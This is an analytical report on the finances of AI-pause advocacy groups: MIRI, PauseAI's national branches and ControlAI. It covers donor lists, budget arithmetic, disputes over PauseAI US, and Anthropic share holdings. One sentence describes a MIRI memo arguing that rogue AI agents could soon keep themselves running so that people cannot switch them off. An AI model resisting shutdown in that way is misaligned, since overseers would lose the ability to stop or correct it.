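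Moskovitz's gift alone could cover MIRI's $2.3 million research budget for more than four years. Most of that budget goes to the technical governance team, which first studied whether governments could monitor the chips used for frontier AI and then wrote the draft agreement for a halt. The team next wanted to make the plan more practical by working out which laws could require chip monitoring, which steps governments could take at different levels of political will, and how to build tamper-proof checks on what chips are doing. MIRI hoped to turn the answers into packages that a sympathetic politician could use immediately.

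The team also advises governments, and it took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Shortly before the fundraiser, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher of the governance team spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board.

The outreach budget is larger, at $3.2 million. It pays for $1.2 million of programmes and a communications team, which had about seven full-time members in late 2025, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. After the book, MIRI planned to produce less new material and use its existing work to help other people warn their own audiences. It also wanted to respond faster to news about AI and keep in closer touch with journalists, allied groups and the safety teams at AI companies.

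By November 2026 some of this had appeared. MIRI had started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and was giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. It had also published memos for policymakers. One collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures as evidence that Beijing is willing to cooperate with other countries on governing AI, which bears on the objection that China would never join a treaty. In another, MIRI argues that people may soon be unable to switch off a rogue AI agent, because such agents will be able to keep themselves running. MIRI had planned to expand before it knew about the two large gifts, so it might have done some of this without them.

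MIRI's updates up to that point did not announce a fundraiser for December 2026. If MIRI spent its median budget in 2026, it would finish the year with about $18 million, enough for a little over two years. Having about two years' worth was enough for it to skip a fundraiser in 2024. If its spending grew to $10 million a year, it would finish 2026 with about $16 million, less than its own target.

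## PauseAI's donors, from large grants to small gifts

PauseAI has usually had only months of funding in hand, while MIRI has usually had enough for more than a year. PauseAI's Dutch, American and British organizations keep separate accounts, and since 2024 each has told supporters that it would soon run out of money.

### The Dutch foundation and its one large grant

The PauseAI Global foundation grew out of a chat server that Joep Meindertsma set up in 2023. It had received about €715,000 by December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI*. Its donor list shows where most of that money came from.

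| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FLI (2025) | €422,961 | 59% |
| Greg Colbourn | about €95,000 | 13% |
| Conjointly, a market-research company | about €83,000 | 12% |
| Everyone else | about €114,000 | 16% |

FLI's grant came from its cryptocurrency endowment. Without that grant, the foundation would have received about €292,000 in just over two and a half years, or roughly €110,000 a year.

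In an early roadmap, written when it had around €90,000 in the bank, PauseAI said its costs were very low because almost everyone was a volunteer. If no more money came, it would hire one organising director and spend the rest on small community projects, which had already received more than €40,000. It would not hire directors for campaigns, press and policy until it had €600,000.

FLI's grant let PauseAI hire sooner. When PauseAI announced the grant in September 2025, it advertised four paid jobs: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French groups. In December a small executive team took over from a leadership group of about twenty people. Maxime Fournes, who had worked for PauseAI full-time and unpaid for two years, became chief executive.

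By June 2026, PauseAI's leaders were warning that their money would last only until October. They needed $300,000 a year to keep the executive team, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to hire staff in several more countries and pay for advertising. The hires planned with $1 million included a policy director, a job PauseAI had first advertised nine months earlier, and a fundraiser to make sure that losing one grant could never close the organisation.

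Small gifts could hardly replace FLI's grant, which was twenty times the €21,000 PauseAI asked for in a December appeal. The appeal was meant to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026, and some larger donors promised to match the donations. PauseAI France has steadier income from more than a hundred dues-paying members, and it employs its own staff.

It is hard to say how much FLI's money achieved. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament and helped organise a march of about 300 people in London, which it calls the largest AI safety protest up to then. But its national groups had planned most of this before the new team arrived, and a volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, proposed and funded the Brussels training event that led up to the parliamentary conference. The grant's clearest effect was to turn a volunteer network that could survive on almost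 no money into a professional organisation that depends on substantial funding.

### The British group on its own

The change affected PauseAI UK next. PauseAI Global had paid all of the UK group's costs, about £100,000 a year, so the group had never asked the public for money. Then the federation decided that national groups should raise their own money. *One year of PauseAI UK* said that Global could pay only until the end of June 2026 and that the group had no funding after that. One reader complained that this urgent news came near the end of a long post.

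Individuals gave about £5,000 soon afterwards. When PauseAI UK appealed on Manifund, it reported about £13,000 in gifts over two months and roughly three months of runway at its lowest level of spending. Its costs for two months were around £16,700, so the gifts covered a little over three-quarters of them. That is a good result for a group with no experience of fundraising, but people give more readily in an emergency, and the group would have to raise slightly more than this every two months to survive without a grant.

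### PauseAI US

PauseAI US had its funding crisis earlier. In 2024 it received several speculation grants, which are quick advances from SFF, and expected more from SFF's main round, but that round gave it nothing. In November it told supporters that it had money only until the end of the year (PauseAI US, 2024).

The organisation asked for $150,000 to reach the middle of 2025. A full year would cost close to $300,000, including $260,000 for salaries. If the appeal failed, Holly Elmore planned to keep it running alone for as long as it could pay her enough to live in the San Francisco Bay Area.

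The appeal on Manifund raised about $100,000. Colbourn gave one Bitcoin, then worth $90,000, so if the total includes his gift, the other donors together gave about $10,000. He said that giving the coin directly let him donate about 32 percent more than selling it and paying British capital gains tax would have. That figure is consistent with a 24 percent tax on a coin that was almost all profit, which would have left him 76 cents of each dollar (1 ÷ 0.76 is about 1.32).

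Manifund was also PauseAI US's fiscal sponsor and kept 5 percent of the group's income. Once PauseAI US had its own 501(c)(3) status, it closed its Manifund page to avoid the fee. It reported income of $288,319 for 2024 in its tax filing.

In her appeal for 2026, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore put the budget at $440,000 and said she hoped to raise $1 million to build a reserve and hire beyond a staff of three. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its $200,000 grant to PauseAI US in May 2026. The grant would cover about 45 percent of that budget, which makes PauseAI US nearly as dependent on FLI as the Dutch foundation is. Both groups' largest known grants came from FLI, so both would be short of money at the same time if it lost interest.

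### The case for a small gift

Colbourn explained his reasons when he donated the Bitcoin. He thinks humanity will probably not survive the next five to ten years without a global moratorium, and that AI safety research is too far behind to help in time. "There's no point being rich when the world ends," he wrote, and he urged other people worth a million or more to give similar amounts. He also said he planned to give about as much to PauseAI Global, and its donor list suggests that he did.

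Michael Dickens, who publishes his giving decisions each year, makes a case that requires less pessimism from donors. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he argues that threats to humanity's existence matter enormously, that misaligned AI is the largest of them, and that donors neglect policy and advocacy far more than technical research. He wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He says nobody knows how to write milder rules that would prevent a catastrophe, but he supports such rules too in case he is wrong.

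Neglect matters because the first dollars in a field usually do more than later ones. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of a field's money does the same amount of good. If *M* is what the field already has and *k* measures how useful the work is, then:

good done = *k* × ln(*M*), so the next dollar adds *k* / *M*

PauseAI Global ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years, an average of under $200,000 a year. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone granted $157 million for technical AI safety, nearly 800 times that yearly average. If doubling either budget did the same amount of good, each added dollar would do almost 800 times as much good at PauseAI Global.

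The ratio depends heavily on what counts as the field. MIRI also campaigns for a halt, and adding its $7.1 million of spending in 2025 to PauseAI's lowers the ratio to a little over 20. The rule also doesn't determine *k*, and someone who thinks protests achieve nothing would have no reason to give to PauseAI, however little money it has.

A donor might also take the lack of money as a warning. During the 2024 appeal, one reader asked Elmore why SFF had turned her down, since a refusal by people who had studied the application could be a reason for others to refuse too. Elmore was still waiting for SFF's feedback. But the reader also worried that good projects go unfunded if everyone copies a handful of grantmakers. Another donor thought big funders might be avoiding pause advocacy because of their ideology, which would make their refusals less informative.

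That donor gave more after PauseAI US led the AI-risk groups in an early count of the EA Forum's donation election, where readers vote on how to divide a pool of money. PauseAI US did not finish high enough to win any of it. Elmore says she spent a lot of time answering demanding questions for the election, though some people who read her answers then gave separately. Small donors rarely have time to investigate a group themselves, so they look at votes and at one another's gifts, and a group that is publicly refused a grant can therefore lose much more money than the grant itself.

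Dickens asked Elmore whether he should donate to PauseAI US or PauseAI Global. She admitted her bias and recommended PauseAI US, her own organization, because the main AI companies are American and she had three full-time staff, including a lobbyist, while Global had no full-time employees and its founder also ran a business. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, Dickens put PauseAI US among his five top candidates and Global among the groups he would fund if he had more money. Global has since hired a professional team.

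The view that grassroots groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety still had support in late 2026, from Vael Gates in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026). Gates thought money would be most useful within weeks rather than months. Gates founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and so has a stake in the argument, but PauseAI's history fits Gates's point that groups that are always short of money become cautious and pass up chances to act.

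### Could protest backfire?

If protests make people less willing to restrict AI, a gift to PauseAI does harm. A critic quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* says the group copies the climate movement without understanding why it worked. AI protesters can't point to a scientific consensus as climate protesters could. The critic thinks people who block an AI company's door while talking about extinction will only look like a caricature of doomsayers.

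The example fits Stop AI better than PauseAI. Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts. But people confuse the two groups. One of Elmore's critics blamed PauseAI for disrupting a talk, then found out that Stop AI had done it.

This confusion became more dangerous in April 2026, when someone attacked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported on the questions both groups then faced. One of Stop AI's founders had already disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said it had removed him in 2025 and had always been nonviolent.

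PauseAI treats nonviolence as a fixed rule and promises to cut ties publicly with anyone who advocates violence. It has been warmer towards protesters who risk only their own health. In its September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI expressed great respect for three people on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, one of whom had belonged to Stop AI, but said it had not organized the strikes.

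Polarisation is a less obvious risk. If one American party adopts the pause as its cause, the other may reject it. Elmore answers that her group works with both parties, and its lobbyist, Felix De Simone, has deliberately met members of each. She also argues that blunt demands help more moderate groups by making their proposals look reasonable, which social movement scholars call the radical flank effect. In a later debate about her conduct, one participant doubted that harsh moral condemnation had done much for animals, a cause Elmore used to work on. Another said scholars broadly agree that the radical flank effect works, but had a low opinion of the field's standards of evidence.

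Nobody seems to have tested the effect on AI policy, though there are a few encouraging anecdotes. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an account by someone who attended a PauseAI training conference, found the group more reasonable than expected and came away supporting its approach. People who choose to spend a weekend at such a conference are probably easier to persuade than most.

### What donors can count

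PauseAI's British group has the best claim to a concrete result. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the institute also had strong reasons to press for access, and Google has not explained the change.

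Other claims of PauseAI's influence are weaker. Its volunteers were among those who asked American senators to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, a margin so wide that PauseAI's calls are very unlikely to have decided the vote.

De Simone lobbied sixteen congressional offices in his first few months in Washington and planned to meet more than fifty others in the next six months. He says many had never heard anyone raise the danger of losing control of AI. If so, even a short meeting could matter, though the number of meetings doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

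PauseAI UK also tracks protest attendance. Turnout at its largest protest rose from fewer than 50 people to about 300 in roughly a year, and the group estimates that attendance doubles about every seven months. One of its two scenarios for success ends with a march of a million people. At the estimated rate, reaching a million from 300 would take almost seven years, which is far too slow if superintelligence is as near as PauseAI fears. The group expects a smaller AI disaster to speed up progress. Its plan is therefore, in effect, to build an organisation that can respond when that happens, and donors may not be able to judge the plan until then.

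Some donors wanted better evidence. One reader of Elmore's appeal for 2026 asked what PauseAI US had won and at what cost, and why Elmore was so confident without numbers. Elmore had argued in the same discussion that most effective altruists don't understand social movements and consider hers a failure unless it wins a complete pause. She thinks shifting public opinion helps with many weaker safety measures along the way.

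An earlier donor had offered Elmore a bet on whether PauseAI would have any obvious successes within five years, or could show that it had reduced the risk to humanity by about 0.005 percentage points. She declined, saying that a bet would waste time because so few of the important claims could be tested. She was probably right that no judge could detect a change that small. But the two of them could have defined "obvious successes", and a group asking strangers for $1 million would benefit from naming a few results it expects to achieve.

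### The quarrel over PauseAI US

Complaints about Elmore's conduct go back some years. After an early protest, a critic accused her of misdescribing its demands. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she called this an honest mistake that she had tried hard to correct, and said she was still handling the media alone. She said more money could have prevented the error, and that she planned to have her first employee check everything the group published.

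The later complaints are about her manner. Elmore publicly condemns people who work at AI companies, including safety researchers, and people who are friendly with them. She has called for something like the Nuremberg trials for those responsible for building dangerous AI. In her appeal for 2026 she told effective altruists, many of them possible donors, that they had "lost the plot" and were no longer worth persuading. Several sympathetic readers replied that she was driving away people who already agreed with her. One thought her tone would instead attract people tired of effective altruism's caution.

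Later in 2026 PauseAI Global publicly disowned the leadership of Elmore's group, PauseAI US. Its email, reproduced in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, said that campaigners should condemn harmful actions but not attack people's character, because it considered such attacks contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. Many readers found that principle too broad. They argued that if AI developers are knowingly risking everyone's lives, it is fair to judge them for it, and that voters need to know whom they can trust. Others defended Elmore's call for trials as a demand for ordinary justice. But some who rejected PauseAI's reasoning agreed with its decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the organisation's name to do it.

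The shared name makes this a financial problem for groups that have no control over Elmore. A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* warned PauseAI that the public doesn't distinguish it from PauseAI US, so each gets credit and blame for what the other does. In the debate over the split, one person said they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought it endorsed Elmore's approach. Another argued that the split was more than petty infighting if big funders disliked PauseAI US and were avoiding PauseAI because of the association.

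Elmore says that public call-outs bring in donations and volunteers, but she has not published figures to check this against. Her hostility to AI companies and their friends was well known by May 2026, but FLI's grant shows that it did not put off every large funder.

SFF might have refused to fund PauseAI even if it had been more polite. According to one commenter on the split, SFF had blocked funding for all advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined broadly enough to include a joke by a fictional character. The commenter said SFF had told PauseAI Global that this was why it could not be funded, and suspected that the refusal had made the group too anxious about offending anyone. SFF's own account is missing, but the commenter's is consistent with complaints about SFF's 2026 eligibility rules. If it is accurate, SFF would have refused PauseAI as an advocacy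 group even if PauseAI US had never existed.

Another commenter suggested that a funder could end the dispute by paying Elmore to hand over the PauseAI name and start a separate, openly confrontational group. As a condition, she would have to be slightly more careful about criticising individuals.

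## ControlAI's undisclosed donors and its $50 million plan

ControlAI does not say who funds it, whereas PauseAI's Dutch foundation publishes a list of its donors. In April 2026, ControlAI asked rich donors for $50 million a year, about seven times what MIRI spent in 2025. It estimated that this funding would give a 10 percent chance of an international ban on superintelligence.

### One donor in a German register

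ControlAI's website describes its staff, legal form and work but doesn't name any donors or give its income. The German parliament's lobby register names one donor, Secure Future Research. According to the register entry (Bundestag, 2026), ControlAI received between €110,001 and €120,000 in gifts from February to December 2025, and Secure Future Research gave an amount in the same range, with no restrictions on its use. Secure Future Research must therefore have given at least 91 percent of the total, and all other donors together less than €10,000.

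The entry does not identify who runs or finances Secure Future Research, so the original source of the money is unclear. It lists a Washington address, so it probably covers only ControlAI's American arm. ControlAI as a whole had almost fifteen staff in 2025, and €120,000 would probably have paid them for only a month or two. Most of its money must have come from elsewhere.

In an online discussion of the $50 million plan, someone replying for ControlAI said the organization could grow a hundredfold, which gives a rough clue to the total. If this referred to the plan's largest budgets, $500 million and $1 billion, ControlAI was spending between $5 million and $10 million a year. But it was a passing remark, and the real figure could be well outside that range.

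As a 501(c)(4), ControlAI's American arm does not have to name its donors, and the group is not on SFF's 2025 awards list. Its donors are probably few and wealthy, since it invites individuals considering gifts of $100,000 or more to get in touch and says it is not set up to take smaller ones. One reader of the plan objected that a mass movement should have hundreds of thousands of people giving $10 to $20 a month, to give it democratic legitimacy. About 280,000 people giving $15 a month would raise the whole $50 million in a year, but ControlAI had only 180,000 email subscribers, most of whom would never become regular donors.

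Donors can have ordinary reasons for staying anonymous, such as friends or an employer in the AI industry. But the secrecy fits poorly with the message of ControlAI, which lists openness among its principles and blames the lack of progress towards a treaty on experts who hide their fears. Lawmakers also can't check whether ControlAI's backers have a financial interest in AI regulation.

### The connection with Conjecture

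ControlAI has close ties to Conjecture, a London company that researches AI safety. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022, according to the company's *Our Story*. Leahy is now ControlAI's US director, and Alfour wrote the $50 million plan with two other people. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had already written with Leahy and Alfour about how to stop the race to superintelligence.

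The staff link is therefore clear, but there is no known payment from Conjecture to ControlAI. Conjecture is a for-profit company whose venture capital investors include Patrick and John Collison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to the EA Forum. Sam Bankman-Fried also invested. Investing in Conjecture did not make any of them a donor to ControlAI, which started in October 2023, almost a year after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed. Conjecture could have helped ControlAI without donating money, for example by lending staff.

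### From a briefing to a treaty

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour work backwards from the treaty they want. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) They argue that the ministers and officials who negotiate treaties rarely take a bold position unless they feel pressure from many sides, so legislators, voters, journalists and colleagues must all be worried. They must be worried specifically about extinction, because a general dislike of AI would produce half-measures. ControlAI once ran a campaign against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction.

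Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is that nobody has explained the danger to lawmakers. ControlAI has met lawmakers more than 300 times, and most had never heard the case before. Staff end each briefing by asking the lawmaker to publicly support a campaign statement. About 120 have agreed, more than 110 of them in Britain, where roughly half of those briefed did so. ControlAI then began to count a more demanding result, public declarations in which lawmakers it had briefed mention extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. It had 21 in Britain, along with two debates in the House of Lords.

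These are good results for a small team, but signatories of the British statement ask for much less than a ban. They warn that superintelligent systems would endanger security and call on the government to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician who wants licensing or safety tests could comfortably sign the statement. The 21 declarations are better evidence that ControlAI's own message is spreading, although a lawmaker can mention extinction without supporting a prohibition.

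In Canada, one ControlAI employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about several parliamentary hearings on AI. In the United States, ControlAI, with roughly one employee, met 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. It would use the $50 million to hire about 18 people for this work, and expects they could meet all 535 members of Congress within three to six months.

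At the pace so far, they would need longer. One person met 18 members in five months, so 18 people would meet about 65 a month and need more than eight months to meet every member. If meetings with staffers counted, they could reach every office in under two months. Miotti expects new hires to do at least as well as the first ones because they will have better materials and a list of supporters to show. That is plausible, but the first members to accept a meeting were probably the easiest to persuade.

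The last step, getting several powerful countries to champion a ban, is the hardest to support with numbers. ControlAI would concentrate on the G7 democracies. One sympathetic reader thought at least 90 percent of its growth should be in the United States, arguing that American politicians pay little attention to foreign examples. ControlAI replied that two or three highly motivated middle powers could get negotiations started, even if Washington later took over. The results it reports go no further than debates, hearings and a proposed amendment on emergency switches for AI. It does not report that any government has agreed to seek a ban.

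### What each budget would buy

Miotti and colleagues describe the budget mainly in terms of staff and activities.

| Work | At $50 million a year | At $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress | About 18 advocates | Two or three times as many US policy staff, with better contacts |
| US state legislatures | About 6 staff in a few states | Part of the larger US policy staff |
| Other countries | More than triple the British work, and match its present level in the rest of the G7 and the EU | No separate figure |
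| Marketing staff | About 6, paid $100,000 to $200,000 | About 20, paid $200,000 to $400,000 |
| Journalists, academics and other public figures | One team for the English-speaking world | A team for each major group, and work in other regions |

The smaller budget would also pay for lawyers and researchers to draft laws for different countries, and for staff to train local organisers. Another $5 million would put one or two advocates in many more countries, including almost all of the G20.

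Few of these items have a price. The clearest figure is $16 million for advertising space. Salaries for the marketing team would add at most $1.2 million, bringing the priced items to about a third of the budget. It is unclear whether the $16 million covers every country or only the United States, which is supposed to get 60 percent of the advertising. If it covers only the United States, total advertising would cost about $27 million, more than half of the budget.

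ControlAI expects the money to buy around two billion views of its advertisements in the United States, ten times its current reach. It assumes a typical YouTube price of $9 per thousand views:

$16,000,000 ÷ $9 × 1,000 ≈ 1.8 billion views

At that price, each American adult would see an advertisement about seven times on average. ControlAI thinks people need to see each of its messages at least seven to ten times to remember it, so this is barely enough for one message. On its more cautious estimate of 800 million views, the average falls to three. It could instead show the advertisements to a tenth of adults about 30 times each. Those adults might well remember the message, but by ControlAI's reasoning governments will act only if awareness is widespread.

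The plan also aims to reach two million supporters within a year. About 2 percent of subscribers currently contact their lawmakers when ControlAI asks them to. At that rate, one email to two million people would produce 40,000 messages, or about 90 for each district in the House of Representatives. ControlAI is confident only that the rate would not fall tenfold. If it fell by nearly that much, the larger list would produce little more than the 3,600 messages the present one can.

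With $500 million to $1 billion, ControlAI could spend most of the extra money on advertising. It thinks it could reach every American at least a dozen times, even on pessimistic assumptions. It could afford an $8 million Super Bowl advertisement but isn't sure that would be worthwhile. It would also like to fund other groups that speak openly about superintelligence, which would make it a grantmaker as well as a campaign. Miotti and colleagues admit that their models break down at this scale, and that trying to predict the overall effect would be "a fool's errand".

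### Where the 10 percent came from

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of a ban at about 10 percent for $50 million a year and 30 percent for $500 million. They say in a footnote that they produced these probabilities "mostly by gut feeling". Two of them guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers. One had first estimated the chance of clearing each major barrier, but worried that adding more barriers would arbitrarily lower the total, and so went with a gut feeling informed by the exercise.

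They posted the plan on an online forum and, in the original title, promised a 10 percent chance of a ban for $50 million a year. One critic called this clickbait and asked what forecasting record would justify trusting the number. The critic saw no argument for 30 percent rather than 3 percent, or even 0.003 percent. Others replied that people in this community often use rough probabilities to express confidence, and that forecasting skill may have little to do with running a nonprofit. The critic said that accurate forecasts of costs and results in past annual reports would be enough. After the authors changed the title, the critic withdrew the objection to it.

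The critic's request was reasonable. Nobody can have a record of predicting bans on superintelligence, but ControlAI could publish forecasts for its current budget, such as how many members of Congress it will meet in the next six months, and later report how accurate they were. This would show whether the group tends to be too optimistic about the early steps, though it would not confirm the 10 percent figure.

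The footnote lists six barriers. ControlAI must keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, its cost estimates must hold, and its methods must work at the larger scale with lasting funding. Extinction from AI must become one of the ten most prominent public issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments must then stay focused on superintelligence. The United States, China and other major powers must join the ban, or the countries that join must be strong enough to deter the rest.

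To have a 10 percent chance overall, ControlAI would need an average chance of about 68 percent of clearing each barrier, assuming it had cleared the ones before. That seems too high for the last three. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public worries less about extinction from AI than about job losses and damage to human relationships. Making extinction risk a top-ten issue in several countries would be a large change, and bringing in China might be even harder.

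ControlAI is optimistic mainly because almost nobody wants to die. Campaigns over abortion or drug laws are expensive because each side has to outspend the other, but no large group favours extinction. ControlAI therefore expects to win with a budget "at least an order of magnitude smaller" than those of other major campaigns. But its own examples cost between $185 million and $400 million, only about four to eight times as much as its $50 million plan.

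People who don't want extinction can still oppose ControlAI's plan if they doubt that extinction is likely. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. AI companies can use that doubt, and ControlAI puts their lobbying at around $100 million or more. ControlAI expects the companies to spread uncertainty whether or not it gets more money, and says its estimate allows for their opposition.

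### If the true chance is lower

The table below shows how the case for giving changes at lower probabilities, assuming one year of spending at $50 million. The estimated cost of saving a life also assumes that AI would have a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people without a ban, and that a ban would remove the danger completely.

| Chance of a ban | Average chance at each of the six barriers | Cost per percentage point | Cost per life saved, on average |
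|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $5 million | $0.63 |
| 1% | 46% | $50 million | $6.25 |
| 0.1% | 32% | $500 million | $62.50 |

The cost per life is:

$50 million ÷ (8 billion × 10% × chance of a ban)

Even at 0.1 percent, the plan looks far cheaper per life saved than the best global health charities, which usually need a few thousand dollars. A donor who accepts these assumptions can find the plan attractive without believing ControlAI's estimate. But almost any serious attempt to prevent extinction looks good by this method, so comparing ControlAI with other work on AI risk is more useful.

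If ControlAI's estimate of 10 percent is right, Coefficient Giving's $157 million of technical safety grants in 2025 would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 3 percentage points to do as much good per dollar as ControlAI. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, the grants would have to reduce it by only about 0.03 points. A donor could reasonably prefer ControlAI in the first case and technical research in the second.

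The table also favors ControlAI by attributing the entire chance of a ban to the money. If the chance were 8 percent without the extra funding, raising it to 10 percent would cost $25 million per percentage point. ControlAI also writes of success within "the next few years" in its plan, and five years of spending would multiply every cost in the table by five.

Even by ControlAI's estimates, larger gifts would buy less per dollar. The first $50 million would raise the chance at a cost of $5 million per percentage point, if the chance would otherwise be zero. The next $450 million, bringing the total to $500 million, would add 20 points at $22.5 million each.

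The plan's possible harms also matter much more if its chance of success is low. One reader argued that warning Elon Musk about AI had helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and that politicians who learned how powerful AI could be might start an arms race. ControlAI replied that entrepreneurs and researchers had done what their careers led them to do, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people and should be more cautious. Both arguments rest on a few historical examples, and governments have built dangerous weapons before. If the chance of a ban is 0.1 percent, the plan would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and a 1 percent chance of raising that risk by one percentage point would cancel the benefit. If the chance of a ban is 10 percent, ControlAI's figure, the same chance of backfiring would hardly matter.

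### Paying for an audience

ControlAI already pays popular video makers to reach more people than its own channel does. The channel's videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration on YouTube received 1.6 million views. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science programme run by the author and video maker Hank Green, which received 1.8 million.

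ControlAI hasn't published what it paid. At the $9 per thousand views assumed in its plan, 3.4 million ordinary advertising views would cost about $31,000. A sponsored video could be worth much more, because viewers chose to watch it and may trust the presenter. It is harder to estimate how many viewers changed their minds or contacted a lawmaker.

Green said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other views seriously and wanted his audience to hear a range of them. His independence may make the message more credible than an ordinary advertisement, but it also means ControlAI can't be sure what its creators will say about superintelligence at other times.

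ControlAI and Green both acknowledged their arrangement. *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of ControlAI's campaign site, also links to an April 2026 Washington Post article about influencers and AI safety. But in its funding plan, ControlAI describes 14 collaborations as "a mix of paid and free" without identifying which were paid.

Build American AI, a pro-industry group, has faced a more serious accusation. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) accused the group of promoting its arguments through TikTok and Instagram influencers who did not disclose that their posts were advertisements. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, but it cites reporting by Taylor Lorenz in WIRED.

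SciShow viewers can learn from a clear sponsorship label that ControlAI paid for the episode, but they have no way to find out who gave ControlAI the money.

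## Anthropic shares, Moskovitz's change of position and the next donors

Shareholders in an AI company can give their shares, or the money from selling them, to groups that want to stop it. This was difficult with Anthropic while it was private, because its shareholders had few chances to sell. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees had already promised to give away much of their stock, and one of its earliest investors had given MIRI $10 million.

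### The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave up

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, in the round that Jaan Tallinn led. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit. According to Forbes, Tuna said this would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article in which the couple's spokesman confirmed the transfer but declined to name the nonprofit.

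Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025, and a year later the Times put it in the billions. Bass (2026), a hostile critic who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares, that they are worth more than $7.7 billion and that they make up most of its portfolio. The couple have not confirmed any of this, and the claim about the portfolio looks doubtful. Forbes reported that the foundation had about $10 billion in late 2025. If that figure included the stake at $500 million and the other assets kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would be about 45 percent of the total.

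The transfer prevents Moskovitz and Tuna from personally profiting from the shares, but it doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. They may still influence how the nonprofit spends its money. If so, a fall in Anthropic's share price would leave them less to give to global health, animal welfare and AI safety. A worldwide halt could cost those causes billions of dollars unless the nonprofit had already sold the shares.

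Selling the shares to other investors would also let the nonprofit fund a halt campaign, since it could make a grant from the proceeds. Anthropic would have no say in the grant, and a later fall in its share price would not affect money already raised.

### How Moskovitz's position changed

Moskovitz has invested in AI since 2012. He told Stratechery that he once expected developers to keep advanced AI disconnected from the internet and to switch it off if anything went wrong. He now calls that idea "so dumb", because connecting AI to the internet was the first thing developers did.

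Moskovitz and Tuna had backed two AI developers that promised to be careful. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, but Moskovitz fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial. Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety, was supposed to be more careful.

In 2025 Moskovitz stepped down as chief executive of his software company, Asana, partly to concentrate on AI safety. He told Stratechery that he had disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers before but had lacked the time to argue his side. By October he thought very powerful AI might arrive soon. He wanted companies to "move a little slower in order to move fast", because a serious accident would set the whole industry back. But he distanced himself from the people calling for a pause and remarked on Eliezer Yudkowsky's "very confident statements".

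A few months later Moskovitz gave $10 million to Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI. He later posted several times on social media that AI, and Anthropic in particular, was advancing too quickly for society to control. On the day of the listing he told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He added, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

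Moskovitz's public position has changed less than the gift suggests. In 2025 he already wanted companies to go more slowly, though he argued then that this would be good for business. By November 2026 he was criticising Anthropic by name and asking all its rivals to slow down too. His call for a slowdown does not mention a treaty or a prohibition on superintelligence.

The gift to MIRI therefore goes further than anything in these statements, and it came before the strongest of them. Moskovitz may have come to agree with MIRI, or he may have wanted to pay for its research on monitoring chips, or for somebody to make the strongest case against the race, without accepting the whole programme. The interview and the statement don't show which explanation is right.

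His personal position is also separate from Coefficient Giving's. Forbes reports that most of the couple's giving passes through their foundation and donor-advised funds, and that Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the grants. The MIRI gift seems to be an exception. It was less than 0.1 percent of Moskovitz's fortune, which Forbes put at $11 billion, so he could easily have paid for it without Anthropic money. Most of the couple's future giving will probably still follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, so halt campaigns would gain much more from a change in those recommendations than from another gift like this one.

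### What the listing could release

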